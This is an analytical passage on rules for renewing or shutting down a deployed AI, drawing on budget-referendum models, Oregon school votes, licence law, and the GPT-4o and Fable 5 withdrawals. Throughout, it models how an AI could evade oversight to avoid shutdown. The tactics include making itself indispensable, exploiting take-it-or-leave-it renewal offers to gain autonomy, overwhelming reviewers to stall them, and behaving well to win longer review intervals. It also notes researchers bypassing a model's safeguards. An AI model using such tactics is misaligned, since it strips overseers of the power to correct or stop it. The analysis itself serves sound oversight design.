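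The more serious danger is that the managers get used to dismissing alarms. Anthropic's classifier had a slower second stage that rechecked everything the filter had flagged. This cut false alarms to 0.4%, but the share of real oversteps that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, because the second stage cleared some that the filter had rightly caught. After 30 false alarms in a year, a manager could easily dismiss a real one too. The safety staff could plant a few faults among the alarms as well as in the monthly file.

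After a clean year, the managers may want to move from monthly to quarterly reviews, which would give three months between reviews to an AI that was behaving well in order to get a longer interval. It would be safer to set the interval by how much damage the AI could do before the next review, and to lengthen it only when the firm has reduced that damage, for example by capping what the AI can spend without a signature.

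## What happens when a lapse is costly?

The examples so far have mostly left out the side effects of a shutdown. When a firm has handed its bookings to an AI and the AI shuts down, deliveries run late, customers complain, and dispatchers have to remember how to plan routes by hand. Such losses lead overseers to accept riskier systems and give an advantage to whoever writes the renewal request.

### A lower bar for renewal

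Write *c* for what the firm loses through the stop itself, on top of the month's benefit it gives up. Stopping the AI is now worth −*c* instead of 0, which lowers both of the belief thresholds worked out earlier. Under shutdown by default, the managers should renew when the probability that the AI is safe is at least

(*l* + *k* − *c*)/(*b* + *l*).

Under continuation by default, they should leave it running when that probability is at least

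(*l* − *k* − *c*)/(*b* + *l*).

With *b* = *l* = 1, *k* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.5, the threshold is 35% under shutdown by default and 15% under continuation by default. The gap is still 20 points, but 35% is lower than the 40% that the managers would require under continuation by default if stopping were free. A firm that adopts a renewal rule and then grows dependent on its AI can therefore end up with a weaker check than it started with.

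| Cost of a lapse (*c*) | Threshold, continuation by default | Threshold, shutdown by default | AI's best chance of renewal under shutdown by default, if the prior is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 35% | 86% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 20% | 100%, by silence |
| 1.2 | 0% | 0% | 100%, by silence |

Of every 100 AIs, 30 are safe. At *c* = 0.5, the best possible briefing leads the managers to renew all 30 safe AIs and about 56 of the 70 unsafe ones, compared with 20 unsafe ones when a lapse was free. At *c* = 1.2, the managers would renew an AI they knew to be unsafe.

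They would be right to do so if a lapse really is that costly. But the AI can influence *c*. With these numbers, every 0.1 it adds to the cost of a lapse has the same effect as raising confidence by five percentage points. This quantifies Carey and Everitt's worry about an AI that makes itself indispensable.

The formula also assumes that the firm pays *c* for every month without the AI. Much of the real cost is probably a one-off, such as retraining the dispatchers, and monthly votes work badly for one-off costs. Managers who are 40% sure that the AI is safe, and expect to learn nothing more, lose 0.4 on average with each renewal, half from running the AI and half from the effort or blame of renewing it. That is less than the 0.5 they would lose from a lapse, so they renew every month. After a year they have lost 4.8, whereas a lapse in the first month would have cost them 0.5 once. They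 should compare a lapse now with a lapse later, because renewing only postpones the one-off cost.

### Take it or leave it

Many renewals also settle how much the AI may do, and in those cases a bad fallback helps whoever makes the offer. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models this with public budgets. An official called the setter, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, a fallback budget fixed by law applies. Each voter has a preferred budget and likes others less the further they are from it. The setter knows all this and proposes the largest budget that at least half the voters will accept.

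If the fallback is at or above what the median voter wants, the setter can't get voters to approve a budget larger than the fallback. If it is below, Romer and Rosenthal prove that lowering it further never reduces the budget voters approve and may increase it. Voters will accept a budget to avoid closing schools that they would reject if the alternative were only a small budget.

Now the routing AI makes the offer. Its autonomy ranges from 0 (off) to 1 (acting without anyone's approval). The managers want 0.4 and dislike too much autonomy as much as too little. They will accept any offer at least as close to 0.4 as the fallback.

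| What the managers get if they refuse | Highest autonomy they accept | Distance from what they want |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full stop) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 (restricted mode) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

When refusal means a full shutdown, the AI can ask for 0.8, twice what the managers want, and leave them no better off than if they had refused. If refusal instead leads to a restricted mode at 0.3, the highest offer they will accept falls to 0.5.

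The last row fits an AI that already runs at 0.6 under continuation by default. The managers would reject anything higher, so autonomy would stay at 0.6. If the firm switched to shutdown by default with a full stop as the fallback, the same managers would agree to 0.8. A stricter default can therefore produce a more powerful AI if the AI controls the offer.

Romer and Rosenthal raised this possibility about a "sunset" bill then before Congress, under which federal programmes would need fresh authorisation at least every five years. They admitted that they were going beyond their formal model, but suggested that the threat of a zero budget could strengthen agencies whose work most legislators wanted to continue, especially if committees were too overworked to review budgets properly. They thought a fallback above zero would control spending better. The Texas sunset reviews may have avoided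 this problem because the agency under review doesn't control the offer.

The managers can escape in the same way, by amending the request. If they can cross out 0.8 and write 0.4, they get 0.4 whatever the fallback is. To do this, they need to know what the AI would do at each setting, and the supplier has to sell a version that can run at 0.4. They also need time, because a request that reaches them on the afternoon of the 30th is in practice a take-it-or-leave-it offer, even if the rules allow amendments.

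Free amendment has a drawback when overseers disagree. Romer and Rosenthal give an example of three voters choosing how much to spend on replacing an old bridge. For some conditions of the old bridge, every option loses to some other option in a majority vote, so open competition never settles on one. A single setter at least produces a decision. Under shutdown by default, a committee that kept switching between options in this way would let the AI lapse, though perhaps no member wanted that.

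### The test in Oregon's schools

Oregon's school districts nearly matched the model. Officials proposed the budget, voters accepted or rejected it, and the fallback depended on a base dating from 1916. In many districts, the fallback was too low to run the schools.

Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, examined 111 districts that voted on budgets for 1971–72. They estimated that a district needed a fallback of about $211 per pupil to keep its schools open. Districts just below that level proposed budgets 14.3% higher than districts just above it did. The margin of error puts the difference between about 4% and 25%, so its direction is clearer than its size. In rare cases, failed votes closed a district's schools for months, so voters couldn't dismiss the threat.

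Officials conceded little after a first refusal. Of the 42 districts whose voters rejected the first budget, 16 put the same budget to a second vote and three raised it slightly. Only ten cut it by more than 2%. All 42 eventually passed a budget, most at the second attempt. Ladha and colleagues suggest that as closure approached, more supporters turned out and some opponents changed their minds. An AI whose request fails on the 20th might likewise do best to resubmit it unchanged on the 29th.

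The voters also seem to have misjudged their fallback. Districts received state aid even if a budget failed, but the estimates are consistent with voters ignoring almost all of it. If they had counted it, nearly every district's fallback would have been above the closure level. The setter's power depends on how bad people *believe* a refusal would be, so a restricted mode that the managers have never heard of, or don't expect to work, won't strengthen their position.

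Later evidence mostly supports the model. From 1987 to 1990, Oregon gave districts a "safety net" that set the fallback at no less than the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this sharply limited officials' ability to use the threat of a costly lapse. For an AI, though, a fallback to whatever it did last month is continuation by default, and it would preserve any excess autonomy the AI already had.

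Not every official exploits the power. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 districts in New York State and found that large ones behaved more like budget-maximisers, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* reports that large Oregon districts used low fallbacks and the implied threat of closure to get more money than voters wanted. Perhaps officials in small districts know their voters better, or meet them more often. The setter model fits an AI only if the AI, or the company selling it, seeks as much autonomy as it can get.

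### Keeping a licence alive

American administrative law can keep a licence from lapsing when the agency is slow to decide on its renewal. Under section 558(c) of title 5 of the U.S. Code (2017), a licence for a continuing activity doesn't expire while a renewal request is pending, as long as the holder applied on time and supplied what the agency's rules require. The licence still lapses if the holder forgets to apply. The EU rule on medicines described earlier works in much the same way.

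The law can also require a very early application. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Effect of timely renewal application* gives most holders of nuclear licences this protection if they apply at least 30 days before expiry, but a nuclear power plant has to apply at least five years before, and a store for spent fuel at least two. This gives the regulator time for a serious review, and a backlog doesn't force the plant to shut down.

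An unlimited extension restores the advantage an AI gets from slowing down its own review. In the earlier example of the slow inquiry, the AI would again gain about four weeks by overwhelming the managers with data.

A capped extension is safer. If the inquiry begins four weeks before expiry and the firm allows two more weeks, the managers finish in time in 82% of cases, up from 68%. An AI that obstructs them gains two weeks at most and still lapses in 45% of cases. The firm could also put the AI in a restricted mode for those two weeks, so that the AI always loses something by delaying.

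### A withdrawal that users reversed

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) reports that there was no notice period and that old conversations opened in the nearest version of GPT-5. On 8 August, after many complaints, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. He later promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement.

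OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o is a rare case in which a widely used AI system that people depended on stopped without warning, although OpenAI presented it as a product upgrade and it wasn't a lapse under a renewal rule. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the protest that followed. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and 27% expressed an emotional attachment to it. One creative professional called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". The posts show what the protesters cared about, but they came from only 381 accounts and can't establish how common those feelings were.

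Many of them also objected to having no choice. Posts making this complaint tended to mention users' rights. Lai thinks this turned private complaints into a collective protest, though the data can't establish cause. If that is right, an expiry date that users have known about for months should provoke less anger than a sudden withdrawal.

OpenAI did not reverse its second withdrawal of GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that the first protest had come partly from people who needed more time to move their work elsewhere, and that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help they had missed. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

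In the terms used here, OpenAI had spent six months reducing *c*. The 0.1% probably overstates the reduction, however, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users and kept a newer one as the default. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, adds that from September the system could switch a sensitive conversation to another model, regardless of which one the user had picked. Even 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people, since ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Some of them are still campaigning, but there are no longer enough of them to make OpenAI reverse its decision.

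The case also suggests that a system's risks and the downsides of stopping it can increase together. Shortly before the first withdrawal, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. This could happen without any intent on GPT-4o's part. The users who depended on it most, and so gave OpenAI the most reason to worry, were probably also the ones who fought hardest to keep it.

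### A withdrawal that ended with new safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later, after the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order came in a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

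The shutdown went much further than the order required. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. If it had been able to cut off only the users the order covered, the same order would have been far less disruptive.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. The company trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, nineteen days after the stop. *The Law of Stop* notes that Anthropic restored access in stages, based on evidence, and that existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this kind of restoration.

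Anthropic maintained that the stop was a mistake. In its tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and it argued that a narrow weakness shouldn't trigger the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It said that applying this standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government never published evidence that would settle the question. The remedy, a new classifier, also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

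GPT-4o came back unchanged within days, while Fable 5 came back after nearly three weeks with a specific weakness repaired. This is probably partly because the government wasn't losing customers and could wait longer. Anthropic's other models also stayed available, so many users still had something to work with. And because Fable 5 was off until the government agreed, Anthropic had a strong reason to produce a fix quickly. We can't tell from two cases that differ in so many ways which of these mattered most.

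### Making a lapse cheaper

Fable 5 now has a small restricted mode. When its classifier blocks a request, it goes to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the user can carry on. After a refusal, the routing firm could similarly let the AI suggest routes but not book or cancel anything.

Suppose this mode brings 30% of the gains from a safe AI, 30% of the losses from an unsafe one, and none of the disruption of a full stop. The managers would then grant a full renewal only if they were at least 64% sure that the AI was safe, whereas 35% would be enough if the only alternative were a full lapse that caused a loss of 0.5. However, an unsafe AI in restricted mode would keep running and do 30% of its damage every month. This might satisfy an AI whose main goal was to stay on in some form. The restricted mode therefore needs its own expiry date, and the managers need the power to end it sooner.

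Substitutes avoid that problem if they don't share the AI's faults. GPT-4o's users had a substitute immediately, and OpenAI considered it the better model, but many users found it worse for creative work and conversation. Wu concludes from 61,846 posts that a new version doesn't necessarily replace the old one for its users. The firm would learn more by having dispatchers do a week of real work with the substitute than by comparing test scores. Wu also draws on research about software interfaces recommending that developers mark a feature as obsolete, tell people what to use instead, and remove it only later.

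Rehearsals show whether any of this works. *Emergency Response* describes how Google engineers deliberately break their own systems, watch what fails and fix the problems they find, including dependencies nobody knew about. If the routing firm switched its AI off for one day each quarter, it would lose about 0.2 a year, assuming the AI is safe and each day without it causes the same loss. If these rehearsals cut *c* from 0.5 to 0.2, the threshold for renewal would rise from 35% to 50%.

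A rehearsal would also correct false beliefs about a lapse, which Oregon's voters had no easy way to do. If the true cost is 0.2 but the AI has convinced the managers that it is 0.5, they will renew the AI when they are only 40% sure that it is safe, and lose 0.2 a month more than if they stopped it. After a few uneventful days without the AI, it would be hard to keep them convinced of the higher cost.

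An abrupt stop can be dangerous, even as a drill. *The Law of Stop* points out that halting an escalator suddenly can injure the people on it, and that shutting down a chemical plant in the wrong order can cause the leak the operators wanted to prevent. A lapse at the routing firm should probably block new bookings at once but let lorries already on the road finish their journeys, with a dispatcher in charge.

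### When the lapse is the mistake

Critics of a shutdown default can fairly say that stopping a useful system also does harm. With *c* = 0.5, stopping a safe AI for a month leaves the firm 1.5 worse off than renewing it. Renewing an unsafe AI loses the firm 1, which is 0.5 worse than stopping it, so a wrongful stop is three times as bad as a wrongful renewal.

If *k* is only the managers' own discomfort, the firm would do best to run any AI that is at least 25% likely to be safe. Under shutdown by default, the managers require 35%, which is 10 percentage points too high, so they stop some systems that the firm should keep. Under continuation by default, they require only 15%, which is 10 points too low, so they keep some systems that the firm should stop.

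The firm loses more from the months in which nobody decides. In the first example, the managers made no decision in 25 of 100 months, or three a year. If the AI is 95% likely to be safe, each lapse loses the firm 1.4 on average, so three lapses lose more than the firm gains in four good months. If the AI is 20% likely to be safe, a lapse saves the firm 0.1. On these numbers, a firm that misses meetings will usually regret an automatic stop.

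The cost of a lapse matters most when it is similar in size to the harm that the overseers fear from an unsafe AI, and it hardly matters when that harm is much larger. With *l* = 10 instead of 1, for example, raising the cost of a lapse from 0 to 0.5 lowers the threshold under shutdown by default only from 93% to 88%.

Some of the harm from a lapse falls on people who have no vote. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a user who said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Overseers who count only their own losses will be too quick to let a system like that lapse. A manager whose budget depends on an AI will make the opposite mistake and keep it running too long.

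Mistaken lapses do less harm if the overseers can reverse them quickly. The firm can allow this and still make it harder for a refused AI to return, as advised earlier, by recording why the AI stopped. If a majority voted against renewal, the six-month bar on a new application applies. If the managers never met, two of them could restart the AI the next morning and keep it in restricted mode until all four can hold the missed vote.
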